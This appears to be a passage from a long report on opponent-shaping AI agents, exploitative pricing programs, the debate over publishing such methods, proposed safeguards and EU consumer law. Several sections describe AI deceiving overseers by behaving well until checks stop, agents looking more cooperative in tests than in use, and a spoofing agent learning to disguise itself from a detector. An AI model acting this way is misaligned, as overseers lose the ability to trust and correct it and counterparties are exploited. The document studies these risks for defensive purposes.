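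Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a program is losing money through bad decisions. An advertiser that keeps paying $2 per click may be bidding well if a click is worth $3 to it, but it loses 50 cents each time if a click is worth $1.50. Hartline reviews methods for inferring a bidder's values from its record. These methods can rule out some explanations, but they can't always identify the right one without more information about the bidder's goals. They also can't show whether someone caused the mistakes on purpose.

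Secrecy could be hiding many more cases. The FTC alleges that Amazon rotated the products in Project Nessie and paused it during the holidays and its Prime Day sale to avoid attracting attention. The public learned how Nessie allegedly worked only years later. But a lack of visible cases isn't evidence of hidden ones, and the known cases are a poor guide to how common the conduct is. Two of the most detailed come from one very large company that regulators chose to investigate.

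The available evidence is also biased towards tactics that people designed. Much of the case against Amazon consists of what employees wrote, and Coscia's programmer could testify about his instructions. If a pricing program learned to get rivals to raise their prices because this raised its profit, its owner might never have discussed the tactic. The prices might look the same as those from a deliberate scheme, but there would be no emails to explain them. In such cases, audits that test the program would be more informative than a search for incriminating messages.

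Agents based on language models could leave a fuller record, since they often negotiate in words. So far, the clearest measurements of losses involving such agents come from experiments like Project Deal, where researchers could compare the same item's price under different models. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, published in October 2026, warns that because AI agents gain more access to people's information and more of their trust, they are "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to set prices. This warning about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't document a case of an agent losing its owner's money to another program. To establish such a case, an investigator would need to compare the agent's deals with what it could otherwise have obtained, and would probably need the seller's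 records as well as the agent's.

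## The argument over developing a dual-use method

Firms tend to keep their pricing programs secret, but academic researchers have published working methods for opponent shaping, sometimes with the code. Several of their papers include a short statement about ethics or societal impact. The researchers and their funders agree that the method could do harm, but disagree about whether developing it makes that harm more or less likely.

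### The case that research protects people

In their ethics statement, Khan and colleagues concede that shaping "can be used for good and bad" but argue that it needs more study. They assume that companies will deploy learning programs anyway, for example in self-driving cars. Ordinary learners already do badly together in settings such as the prisoner's dilemma, and language models have similar problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI systems interacting, describes a 2024 test in which 15 models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but if shaping can repair such failures, leaving it undeveloped also has a downside.

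Khan and colleagues add that understanding how shaping works will make it easier to control agents that use it. Garcia Segura and colleagues likewise hope their work on language models will help others develop countermeasures.

Shaping also has an advantage over the many methods that get learners to cooperate by changing their objectives, for instance by rewarding fairness. A company that cares only about profit has little reason to use those methods, but it might well build a shaper, because a shaper serves its own principal. If selfish shapers reliably brought about cooperation, nobody would have to persuade companies to be generous.

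The experiments only partly support this hope. Khan and colleagues tested Shaper in three games where the players' interests partly coincide. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper's naive partner did far better than it would have with another naive learner. In the ordinary repeated version, Shaper exploited its partner. In the coin-collecting game, the partner averaged −3.35 per game, while pairs of naive learners finished slightly above zero. The paper's claim that shaping "tends to find more prosocial solutions" in complex games therefore rests mainly on one game. M-FOS and ShapeLLM also exploited naive partners in the prisoner's dilemma until researchers changed their rewards, so ending the exploitation required a deliberate human choice.

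The Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS defends publication by comparing it to reporting security flaws. Simple learning algorithms were exploitable before anyone built M-FOS, and the article argues that exposing a weakness is better than hoping nobody finds it. Earlier work on extortion strengthens this argument. An attacker didn't need M-FOS to extort someone in the prisoner's dilemma, because Press and Dyson had published formulas for doing so ten years earlier.

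The comparison with security research has limits. Security researchers usually warn a product's maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish, but naive learners have no single maker to warn. Fixing them is also harder than patching a product, because a learner that nobody can manipulate may also be one that nobody can lead into cooperation. And while a typical security report describes one flaw in one product, M-FOS is a general procedure for finding flaws, which attackers could use to look for victims as well as developers to test their agents before release.

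Khan and colleagues also judged that "immediate negative societal influence is unlikely", because research on shaping was at an early stage and had few practical uses. The prediction has held up so far, in that no public case shows a shaper taking money from a deployed AI agent, but the reasons behind it have weakened. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported that nobody had yet really transferred shaping to language-model agents. Garcia Segura and colleagues did so eight months later, using a single graphics processor. Duque and colleagues describe a method that works with more than two agents, even when each sees only part of what is happening. Large companies have also begun to use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. Researchers can't withdraw a published method when conditions change, so they need to consider its later effects as well as its immediate ones.

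### The case for caution

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, takes a more cautious position, although the Foundation helped to fund Khan and colleagues' work. It groups shaping with three other abilities that can serve good or bad ends:

- *Commitment* means binding oneself to a future action in a way that others believe. It makes promises credible, but also threats.
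- *Theory of mind* means working out what others think and feel, which helps an agent to cooperate with them or to deceive them.
- *Punishment* can uphold a fair rule or enforce an unfair demand.

The main worry in the course is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend. Such a system would be much more dangerous if it were also good at influencing others. People who supervise an AI system decide how closely to check it based on its record, so a misaligned system could shape their behavior too. It might behave well until they stopped checking, much as the selfish adversary in the trust game repaid people generously until they had invested more.

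The course therefore recommends *differential technology development*, trying to develop protective technologies before risky ones. Its example is the seat belt, which would have saved more lives if it had arrived before the fast car. The course acknowledges that this approach is hard to apply, because few people could have foreseen the need for seat belts before the first car accidents. It also advises researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and to consult colleagues who care about safety.

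In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) raises similar doubts about a research agenda he wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced AI could cause severe suffering. He warns that research on credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. People might also apply simplified models of rational behaviour too literally, as some critics believe strategists did during the Cold War. A later agenda from the same group, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems could lock in incompatible demands. If two agents are dividing $100 and each has irrevocably committed to accepting no less than $60, they can't reach a deal, however intelligent they are.

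One argument for developing the method is that the ability to influence others may be needed to contain dangerous AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that cooperating AI systems could restrain those that are selfish or seek power. It supports research on cooperation as long as the work doesn't advance general AI capabilities too much.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives another reason for optimism, arguing that gains in cooperation add up while gains in coercion tend to cancel out if everyone makes them. Similarly, two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other. But the argument assumes that the new abilities spread widely, and it works better for coercion that transfers money than for coercion that destroys things.

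If academics held back from this research, a company could still train a shaper on its own data, and outsiders might be less able to recognise it. This is a good reason to study shaping, but a weaker reason to publish ever more powerful versions of it.

### Who chooses the shaper's goal

A third view is that shaping is neutral and its effects depend on the goal someone gives the shaper. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* describes an agent built on this principle, which learns to hide or reveal its role, whichever earns more reward. ShapeLLM also fits this view, since changing one reward turned exploitation into cooperation.

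The principal usually chooses the goal and may profit from exploitation. Suppose two firms could deal with each other for 100 rounds at ShapeLLM's payoffs, 3.96 per round for exploitation and 3 for cooperation, but a firm that discovers it is being exploited leaves for good. Cooperation would earn the shaper's owner 300, so exploitation would earn more only if it lasted at least 76 rounds. An alert partner that can leave therefore gives a selfish firm a reason to cooperate, but a marketplace that can easily replace any seller who leaves has much less reason to do so.

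In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that power also matters in a related technology, the use of language models to simulate how groups of people behave. A simulated crowd could help officials plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most harm. In their view, the difference lies in the power that a simulation's users have over the people it represents, and good intentions aren't enough to make it safe.

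Even a well-meaning principal may not get the goal it wanted. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out vulnerable users although it was rewarded only for user approval. Testing might not reveal the problem. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for cooperation between language models, warns that AI systems may seem more cooperative in tests than they are in use. This is a particular risk with shapers like Meulemans and colleagues' agents, which extorted only simpler learners.

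*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* suggests that its method would be easier to audit than most, because a developer can see which beliefs the agent is trying to create. That would help an honest developer find mistakes, but it wouldn't protect the people whose beliefs the agent is shaping unless they, or someone acting for them, could see them too.

### If everyone had a shaper

The Cooperative AI Foundation's article suggests that widespread adoption of M-FOS could be a countermeasure. M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, so there would be no extortion if everyone used them. The article contrasts this with an estimate that extorters could grow to about 40% of a human population before defecting against one another held them back.

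Lu and colleagues' scores show what might happen on the way there. Suppose people pair up at random to play the researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Some use M-FOS and the rest use naive learners.

| Share of people using M-FOS | Average for an M-FOS user | Average for a naive learner's owner |
|---|---|---|
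| Almost nobody | 2.49 | 1.02 |
| Half | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| Almost everybody | 1.99 | 0.86 |

Players always score higher by switching to M-FOS, and once everybody has switched, they all score nearly twice as much as when nobody had it. This is the strongest argument for universal shaping. But early adopters lose 0.50 per round as others adopt it, so they have a reason to keep the method secret or expensive. Anyone who can't switch ends up worse off than before.

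The article acknowledges the danger of unequal access. It predicts more advanced versions that can exploit M-FOS itself, and warns that if people can defend themselves only by buying a more capable algorithm each time, rising computing costs could widen existing inequalities.

This is less alarming because Garcia Segura and colleagues needed little computing power, although shaping a large commercial model would probably take much more. The simplest defence, always defecting, also requires almost no computing power. People without good algorithms might therefore lose the benefits of cooperation more often than they are exploited. But to defend themselves they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and the participants in Project Deal mostly didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices.

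It's also doubtful that shapers from different companies would cooperate. Khan and colleagues trained three kinds of shaper against naive learners, then paired them in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two Shaper agents averaged 16.48, compared with 5.56 for two naive learners. But when Shaper was paired with M-FOS, they earned only 7.32 and 5.08. Two agents using a simpler method, the Good Shepherd, earned nothing from each other, although a Good Shepherd agent did well when paired with Shaper.

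Disagreement about what counts as cooperation causes further problems. In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in 2021 that separately trained LOLA agents often reached outcomes that left both worse off than another available outcome would have. Such agents didn't have this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. Business deals are usually more like the concert game, because many prices are acceptable and each side prefers a different one.

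*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* doubts that requiring every company to use the same algorithm would help avoid these failures when independent, self-interested companies develop their own agents.

### Why cooperation needs punishment

An agent that can't respond to bad treatment is easy to exploit, so building agents without influence over others may not be the safest way to avoid the risks of that influence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. If the cooperator instead stops cooperating for good once its partner defects, the partner gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so defecting leaves the partner worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one in three.

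Social norms work in a similar way. They depend on sanctions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, and can't function among agents that can't impose them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of a contract, which lets two parties trust each other because each accepts a penalty for breaking it. A ban on all influence would therefore remove one of the main supports for cooperation, as well as an agent's ability to resist exploitation.

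This doesn't justify every kind of shaper. Tit-for-tat punishes defection without modelling how the other side learns, and a programmer can write it in one line. Agents that plan across hundreds of their partner's learning steps need a separate justification. One may be that real situations are more complicated. As Khan and colleagues point out, cooperation in driving involves a sequence of actions, and tit-for-tat is hard to write for a motorway. An agent may have to learn which responses encourage others to drive considerately.

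A more useful distinction is between fair and unfair punishment. After a round in which both players cooperated, tit-for-tat always cooperates again, while the extortion strategy described earlier defects a fifth of the time. A rule against punishing cooperative partners would therefore allow tit-for-tat and forbid extortion. To apply that rule in a real negotiation, however, someone would first have to decide what counts as cooperating.

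Agents that try to punish fairly can still punish offences that never happened, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among the possible causes of conflict between AI systems. For example, if two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, they start taking turns punishing each other. Each then gets an average payoff of 2 per round instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the cycle. Agents that can punish therefore also need to detect defection accurately and sometimes forgive it.

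### Which research protects people

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes looking for abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Sending ordinary messages may be one, since people can ignore a channel that keeps misleading them. Making contracts may be another, because a contract needs everyone's agreement, whereas one party can commit to a threat alone. Shaping has neither safeguard. It doesn't require the learner's consent, and it works through the results the learner gets, so the learner can't ignore it without ceasing to learn from those results.

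Another useful test is whether a defence still works after an attacker has read about it. Non-manipulable learning rules pass because their guarantees hold even against a shaper that knows the exact rule. Attackers can learn from research on these rules which common rules are weak, but the owners of weak learners can also use it to switch to a better rule.

Methods for detecting extortion are less secure, because a shaper can train against a published detector and learn to stay just below its threshold. They could still limit the damage. Suppose a detector catches any strategy whose gains over mutual defection are more than twice its partner's. An extorter that had been gaining three times as much as its partner would have to reduce its demands, and a fully cooperative victim's payoff would rise from 1.80 to about 2.14 per round. But sellers colluding to keep prices high could use similar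 technology to catch a rival that offered discounts.

Simulations of people or learning programs are harder to classify. A company could use one to find out whether its agent is easy to exploit, and a shaper could use the same simulation to practise. Luo and colleagues would restrict how people use simulations that inform government policy rather than ban the technology. They also want someone outside the commissioning organisation to check each simulation. They expect even voluntary guidelines to be more effective while the field is small, which is also a reason for shaping researchers to agree on guidelines early.

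For language-model agents, research on attacks is more advanced than research on defence. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper exploited every version of the victim they tested. A follow-up study could keep the same shaper but give the victim a simple safeguard, such as switching to constant defection whenever its average payoff falls below 1. Researchers could measure how well the safeguard protects the victim, and how often it ends cooperation unnecessarily, without making the shaper more powerful.

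## Safeguards proposed for agents, marketplaces and audits

A learning rule that can't be manipulated protects only those whose agents use it, and most people don't know how their agent learns. Other safeguards restrain the shaper, limit what an agent may agree to, or let outsiders check how a program has behaved. So far, the evidence for them comes mainly from simulations and theory.

### Training an agent not to manipulate

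*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a trading program rewarded only for profit would discover spoofing on its own. The simulated stock market contained about 1,000 other traders. Ten of them predicted short-term price moves from the list of unfilled orders, which made them easy to mislead.

Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed buy orders slightly below the market price to suggest demand, waited for others to bid the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. A neural network learned to recognise this pattern in sequences of 20 actions, and made 37 mistakes on roughly 522,000 new sequences. Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a Q-learner that could buy, sell, place orders below the market price and cancel them. It learned to spoof even though its reward had no term for spoofing.

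The detector gives each sequence a score $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and Byrd used this score to restrain the learner in two ways. The first method shrinks the reward for a profitable trade from $r$ to $r(1-\theta)$, so a $100 profit counts as only $10 if the score is 0.9. The second method changes how the agent chooses its actions. Before the agent acts, the detector scores the recent history that would result from each possible action, and the agent becomes less likely to choose actions with high scores.

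| Agent | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score | Average result for traders who read the order list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestrained | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Reweighted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Both methods cut the spoofing score by about 90% or more, and the agent kept roughly a third of its profit. It also avoided the unrestrained agent's rare but enormous losses. Byrd suspects those losses occurred when someone accepted an order the agent had meant to cancel.

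The restrained agents may still have been manipulating the market. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't cancel orders, and the traders who read the order list lost nearly 50 times as much. Some of the extra profit may have come from legitimate uses of a wider choice of orders. But the detector had learned from a single hand-written strategy, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises, so the agents may also have found a form of manipulation it missed.

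An agent can also find spoofing worthwhile despite the penalty. If a trade earns $300 and has a score of 0.5, it counts as $150, so the agent will prefer it to an honest trade worth $100. An agent might also learn to fool the detector. Byrd describes a 2020 study in which Wang and Wellman trained a spoofer and a detector against each other. The spoofer learned to disguise its orders as market making, the ordinary practice of offering to both buy and sell. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews several such simulations and concludes that spoofing by trading agents arises often and makes prices more volatile.

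The method would need changes before it could restrain opponent shaping, which can unfold over a much longer period. In the opening case, the price changed only once in 1,200 rounds, so a detector that processed 20 rounds at a time would almost always get a constant price. Restraint also costs the shaper's owner money, so Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require it, preferably with several detectors working together.

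### Rules of conduct for negotiating agents

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. Two anonymous sources familiar with the company's thinking said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article about the report, gives haggling, customer-service disputes and salary offers as examples of what the agents might handle. Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网.

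Anthropic has explored the idea of a document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. Such a mandate could block some kinds of shaping regardless of how the agent learns. In the opening case, a rule against paying more than an item is worth would have stopped every purchase after round 600, and the buyer would have kept 300 instead of nothing. But the rule wouldn't protect buyers in the auction with the falling minimum price, where they overpay without ever bidding more than the item is worth to them.

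Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) suggests giving a buyer's agent a firm budget and letting it accept clearly good deals on its own. When the agent has a specific doubt, it should ask the seller for evidence, and it should consult the user only if the amount in doubt exceeds the cost of the delay. A seller that worked out this threshold could keep each overcharge just below it. If the agent consults its user only about doubts of $10 or more, a hundred overcharges of $9 would cost the user $900 without the agent ever consulting them. The agent would therefore also need to keep a running total of the amounts in doubt.

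Agents can also give information away by consulting their users. *Paying to Know* (2026), a proposal for markets in which agents buy verified facts about products, points out that a seller can learn a lot about what a buyer would pay from the questions it asks and when it walks away. If agents often come back from their users with a higher limit, sellers will learn to refuse the first offer.

Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be suspicious of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The right amount of suspicion depends on the stakes. Suppose a deal gains the user $20 if the other side is honest and loses $80 if it isn't. If $p$ is the chance of dishonesty, the expected gain is

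$$20(1-p) - 80p = 20 - 100p,$$

so the agent should refuse when $p$ is above 20%. If the possible loss is $980, it should refuse when $p$ is above 2%. An agent that ignores this difference is easy to shape, because a seller can earn its trust cheaply in small deals and then betray it in a large one.

Users may lose little in some settings if their agents follow a norm of respecting fair outcomes. According to Colliander, ruthless agents in Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than agents that also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus produced six times that gain, so rules of conduct would leave the larger source of inequality in place. The advantage of ruthlessness may be greater between strangers with real money at stake.

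The Project Swap researchers also compared AI agents with human brokers and advisers. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and both brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. That test would address the main weakness they found in the experiment. To prevent exploitation, the certificate would also have to cover how an agent treats weaker partners, since Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with agents of the same type but extorted naive learners.

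### Proving how a seller's agent set its price

A buyer's agent may be unable to tell whether the seller's program set a price using the promised rule, or what information the program has about how much the buyer values the item. Xie's model shows why it matters which of these the seller can prove.

In one of Xie's numerical examples, scaled up to dollars, an item is equally likely to be worth $100 or $300 to the buyer, and neither agent knows which. The seller's data is right 78% of the time and the buyer's 72% of the time. The buyer's agent must keep at least 20% of the item's estimated value for its principal. The table shows what that agent will pay when its own data suggests a low value.

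| What the buyer's agent knows about the seller's data | Estimated value | Highest price it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $156 | $125 |
| It also suggests a low value | $120 | $96 |
| It suggests a high value | $216 | $173 |

Proof that the program followed its rule shows the buyer's agent only that the program didn't break its promise in order to charge more, so the estimate stays at $156. Proof of what the seller's data showed can change the estimate and so persuade the buyer's agent to pay $173. If the sale would have gone ahead at $125 anyway, this second proof only moves $48 from the buyer to the seller.

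Even a seller that keeps its promise may not make a sale. Suppose the seller has promised to leave the buyer the same 20%, and its data suggests a high value. Going by that data alone, it estimates the value at $256 and charges $205. The buyer's agent refuses, and would still refuse after seeing the seller's data. The two agents are applying the same rule to different estimates. In general, if the seller promises a share $\eta$ of its estimate $m_S$ and the buyer requires a share $\sigma$ of its estimate $m_B$, they can trade only if

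$$(1-\eta)\,m_S \le (1-\sigma)\,m_B.$$

Xie also explains why sellers may offer too little proof or too much. Suppose a proof costs the seller $5. If it shows that the program obeyed its rule, it might earn the seller $3 from extra sales and save the buyer $4 on checking. Together they would gain $2, but the seller won't pay $5 to earn $3. The seller also ignores that other sellers might benefit if buyers became less suspicious in general. Now suppose the proof reveals the seller's data and raises the price by $8 in a sale that would have happened anyway. The seller pays the $5, the buyer loses $8, and together they are $5 worse off.

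In another of Xie's examples, proof that the seller obeyed its rule benefits both sides. Without that proof, the seller's program sometimes charges a high price that only the keenest buyers will accept, and the buyer insists on 25% of the estimated value. When proof is available, the seller commits to the lower price and the buyer asks for only 5%. On the same dollar scale, the seller's payoff rises from about $85 to $110, before the cost of the proof. Xie's figures imply that the buyer's payoff rises from about $24 to $56, because the buyer no longer needs a strict limit, which is costly to set up and rejects some good deals.

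The result is fragile, because the buyer relaxes its limit in response to proof only if the strict limit costs it between about $22.00 and $22.80. Below that range, the buyer stays strict despite the proof, and above it, the buyer never adopts the strict limit. Xie has no experimental data yet, so it's unclear how often real buyers would respond this way.

A shaper could also obey a published rule and still exploit a learner. The seller in the opening case could announce its price schedule in advance and prove that it had kept to it, but a buyer's program that learned only from its past results would lose just as much as before. The proof would protect the buyer only if the program read the rule and acted on it.

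### Auditing a program's prices

Regulators could also check a pricing program's records for evidence of harmful pricing. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that doesn't require the program's source code or evidence of its owner's intentions. They designed it to detect collusion, but it can also catch some kinds of exploitation. The regulator needs a plausible range for the seller's costs and, for each round, the price the program posted, the quantity it sold, and the probability it gave each possible price.

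The probabilities let the auditor estimate what would have happened at other prices. Suppose a program randomly charges $10 in 90% of rounds and $9 in the rest. Over 1,000 rounds, it sells 405 units at $10 and 60 units at $9. Dividing each figure by the share of rounds at that price gives an estimate of 450 sales if it had always charged $10 and 600 if it had always charged $9. Whether charging $10 was a mistake depends on the seller's cost per unit.

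| Cost per unit | Estimated profit at $10 | Estimated profit at $9 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2,250 | $2,400 |
| $6 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $8 | $900 | $600 |

The full audit measures swap regret by making this comparison for every price the program used and every price it could have used instead. It repeats the calculation for each plausible cost and keeps the lowest result. The seller passes if that result is below a set threshold.

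Passing therefore shows only that the program's prices made sense for some plausible cost, given how the market behaved at the time. In the table, a regulator who knew the cost was $5 would see that the seller was missing out on profit by charging $10, which may be a sign of collusion. A regulator who thought the cost could be $6 or more would have to let the seller pass.

The same thing happened in a simulation in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025). Two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost, the first Q-learner had an estimated regret of about 0.012 per round, twice the example threshold of 0.006. But if the regulator thought its cost could be as high as 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and it passed. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest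 that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, and that pricing software could be required to record the cost its user enters.

The original audit required sellers to try every price from time to time. The refined version drops this requirement by assuming that a price the seller never tried would have sold as many units as the nearest lower price it did try. This makes the seller's regret look higher, so a seller can't pass the audit by hiding information.

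The audit may need a huge amount of data. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices up to $1, uses each at least 2% of the time, and must keep its regret below 5 cents per round. Under the researchers' formula, guaranteeing a correct verdict with 95% confidence takes about 1.7 billion rounds. The audit can work with far fewer (the simulation used a million), but it is still best suited to large online markets.

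Whether the audit would catch a shaper depends largely on what the shaper gives up to set its trap. The seller in the opening case gave away 600 items to a program that decided whether to buy without seeing the price. The audit would hold the buyer's decisions fixed, so it would count 600 in lost revenue and fail the seller, whatever the seller's costs. But it might also fail a shop that gave out free samples for honest reasons.

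An audit for regret would pass a shaper that sacrifices nothing. In the three-action game, Up and Down both earned the shaper 0 while the learner played Left, and Down was the shaper's best move once the learner switched to Right. The shaper therefore had no regret of either kind, but the learner had a swap regret of 490, so an audit of both would pass the shaper and fail its victim. The game's payoffs do not support Hartline, Wang and Zhang's claim that the shaper in Deng and colleagues' example has lasting regret.

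The audit is stronger in pricing markets, which it was built for, than in the three-action game. If two competing sellers both keep their swap regret low, they can't both earn more than they would in any competitive equilibrium. So if both do earn more, at least one will fail the audit. Testing only for ordinary regret isn't enough. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based rival into charging high prices, and both earn more than they would under competition while keeping their ordinary regret low. Even with the stricter test, the seller that fails could be the one that was manipulated.

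The audit may therefore be as useful to potential victims as to regulators. A firm could run it on its own pricing program to check whether the program keeps missing profitable alternatives, even if the firm doesn't know who is exploiting it. The result covers only the period tested, so a shaper that behaves well among capable rivals could pass the audit this year and exploit a simpler program next year.

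### Identities, records and disclosure

Many of these measures work only if agents can tell whom they are dealing with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists secure protocols for interactions between agents among the defences that still need development. In Xie's model, a seller that asks for more than the buyer's limit makes the buyer less willing to trade with it later, even if the buyer refuses the offer. This can make restraint profitable, but only if the buyer can trace the offer to that seller and the seller can't return under a new name.

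A lasting identity may not be enough, because buyers' suspicion fades. In Xie's main example it falls by 22% each period, so less than half is left after three periods. A patient seller could overcharge, behave well for a while and then overcharge again.

Marketplaces could keep permanent records instead, but rating sellers by a simple average of past deals would repeat the buyer's mistake in the opening case. After 600 good deals, a seller could make almost 600 bad ones before its average fell below half. If the rating covered only the last 50 deals, it would fall below half after 26 bad ones. *Paying to Know* proposes that reviewers lose reputation and future income if their claims turn out to be false. That deters lying only if the reviewer stands to lose more than a seller would pay for a false review.

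Xie recommends that transaction records list separately what the user authorised, which data the seller's program was allowed to use, where its evidence came from, whether it followed its rule and how the deal turned out. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already separates the user's signed authorisation from the payment. Such a record can settle a dispute over whether an agent had permission to buy something, but it doesn't show that the price was fair.

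The participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when they had a weaker agent, so telling people which model is acting for them, and how it compares with the alternatives, would help them choose. Telling the other side is riskier, because a company that knows it is facing a particular model can practise against copies of it beforehand. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, agents also stopped cooperating when they learned at the start who their opponent was. A marketplace could avoid these problems by telling the agent's owner and regulators which model it is, but not the other agent.

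Buyers are safer when sellers keep a lasting identity, but if buyers keep one too, sellers can study how each buyer reacts. Xie warns that sellers could use AI to predict which customers will quickly forgive an overcharge, and then target them. A price cap wouldn't stop this targeting, but a ban on using such predictions could, if compliance could be proved. The same kind of proof could show that a seller's program hadn't used records of its earlier dealings with a customer. It would offer less protection against a shaper that had already practised on the customer's model, because such a shaper may not need records of the individual.

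Buyers' agents could also limit what they remember. If the buyer's program in the opening case cleared its totals every 50 rounds, it would try the expensive item once in each of the last 12 periods, lose 1/2 each time and stop buying. Its owner would keep 294 of the 300 it had gained. But a seller that knew about the resets could repeat the scheme every 50 rounds, with 25 free items followed by 25 at a price of 1, and the owner would again end with nothing. Clearing the totals at unpredictable times would make the scheme riskier, since the seller might give away items just before a reset. Resets would also erase the program's record of which sellers had treated it well, so honest sellers would have less reason to do so.

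## Laws that apply to exploitative agents

Most of these safeguards are voluntary, so someone who has already lost money will want to know whether the law can help. Nora, a fictional customer, has an AI agent that buys a sack of cat food every week. Several shops sell it for $20. At first, the agent compares prices before every order, but each time it finds that no shop is cheaper than its usual one, it waits longer before comparing again.

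The shop's pricing program has one goal, to increase profit. By trial and error, it learns to charge Nora's agent $18 for the first 12 weeks, by which time the agent compares prices only once a quarter. It charges $25 for the other 40 weeks of the year, except in the three weeks when it predicts a comparison and goes back to $18.

Nora pays $1,195 for the year. If her agent had compared prices every week, which would have cost almost nothing, she would have paid at most $1,040. By the earlier test, the shop exploited her, and she lost at least $155. But nobody at the shop planned this, every price it quoted was accurate, and it made no agreement with a competitor.

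### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including, under Article 5(1)(a), some systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out three main conditions for this ban: the system uses such a technique, its aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, and this distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

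According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even without intent to manipulate, so the shop can't defend itself by saying that nobody planned the scheme. The wording in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* makes clear that the ban covers both selling and using a banned system, so the software's developer and the shop could both be liable.

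It is harder to say whose behaviour the program distorted. The ban refers to "a person or a group of persons", and the technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision. Nora's agent made each decision to buy a sack, and it isn't a person. The ban does allow for harm to someone other than the person manipulated, so it could cover a program that tricked a purchasing manager into wasting an employer's money. But in Nora's case the manipulation was aimed at software, and only the harm fell on a person.

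She could argue that the program distorted her own behaviour through her agent, since she kept paying the bills and saw no reason to replace it. The argument would be stronger if the agent had asked her to approve each order. The agent would then have recommended the shop based on an old comparison, and she would have made an ill-informed decision herself.

No court or regulator seems to have settled the point. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026), a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, describes the ban as vaguely worded and untested in commerce between agents. He lists the lack of any EU rule protecting AI agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in consumer law. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support the series his paper belongs to. They have an interest in agents' success, so they might welcome such a rule.

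Nora would also have to show significant harm. A loss of $155 may be too small on its own, but the ban also covers harm to groups, and if 10,000 people using the same agent each lost that amount, the total would be $1.55 million.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. If Nora used a weak agent because she couldn't afford a better one, she might argue that the program exploited her economic situation. But the program took advantage of a habit in the agent, and a rich customer with the same agent would have lost just as much.

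### Unfair-practices law in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is broader. A practice can be unfair without a false statement if it falls short of the care expected of a professional trader and is likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. A regulator wouldn't have to prove intent. Here too, though, a consumer means a human being. Busch explains that EU consumer law assumes throughout that people make the purchasing decisions, and many of its rules concern buttons and notices that an agent connecting directly to a shop's computers never encounters.

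Busch expects agents to resist countdown timers, nagging and emotional advertising better than people do, though he says researchers still need to test this. Such resistance wouldn't have helped Nora, whose agent lost money by drawing a reasonable conclusion from accurate prices.

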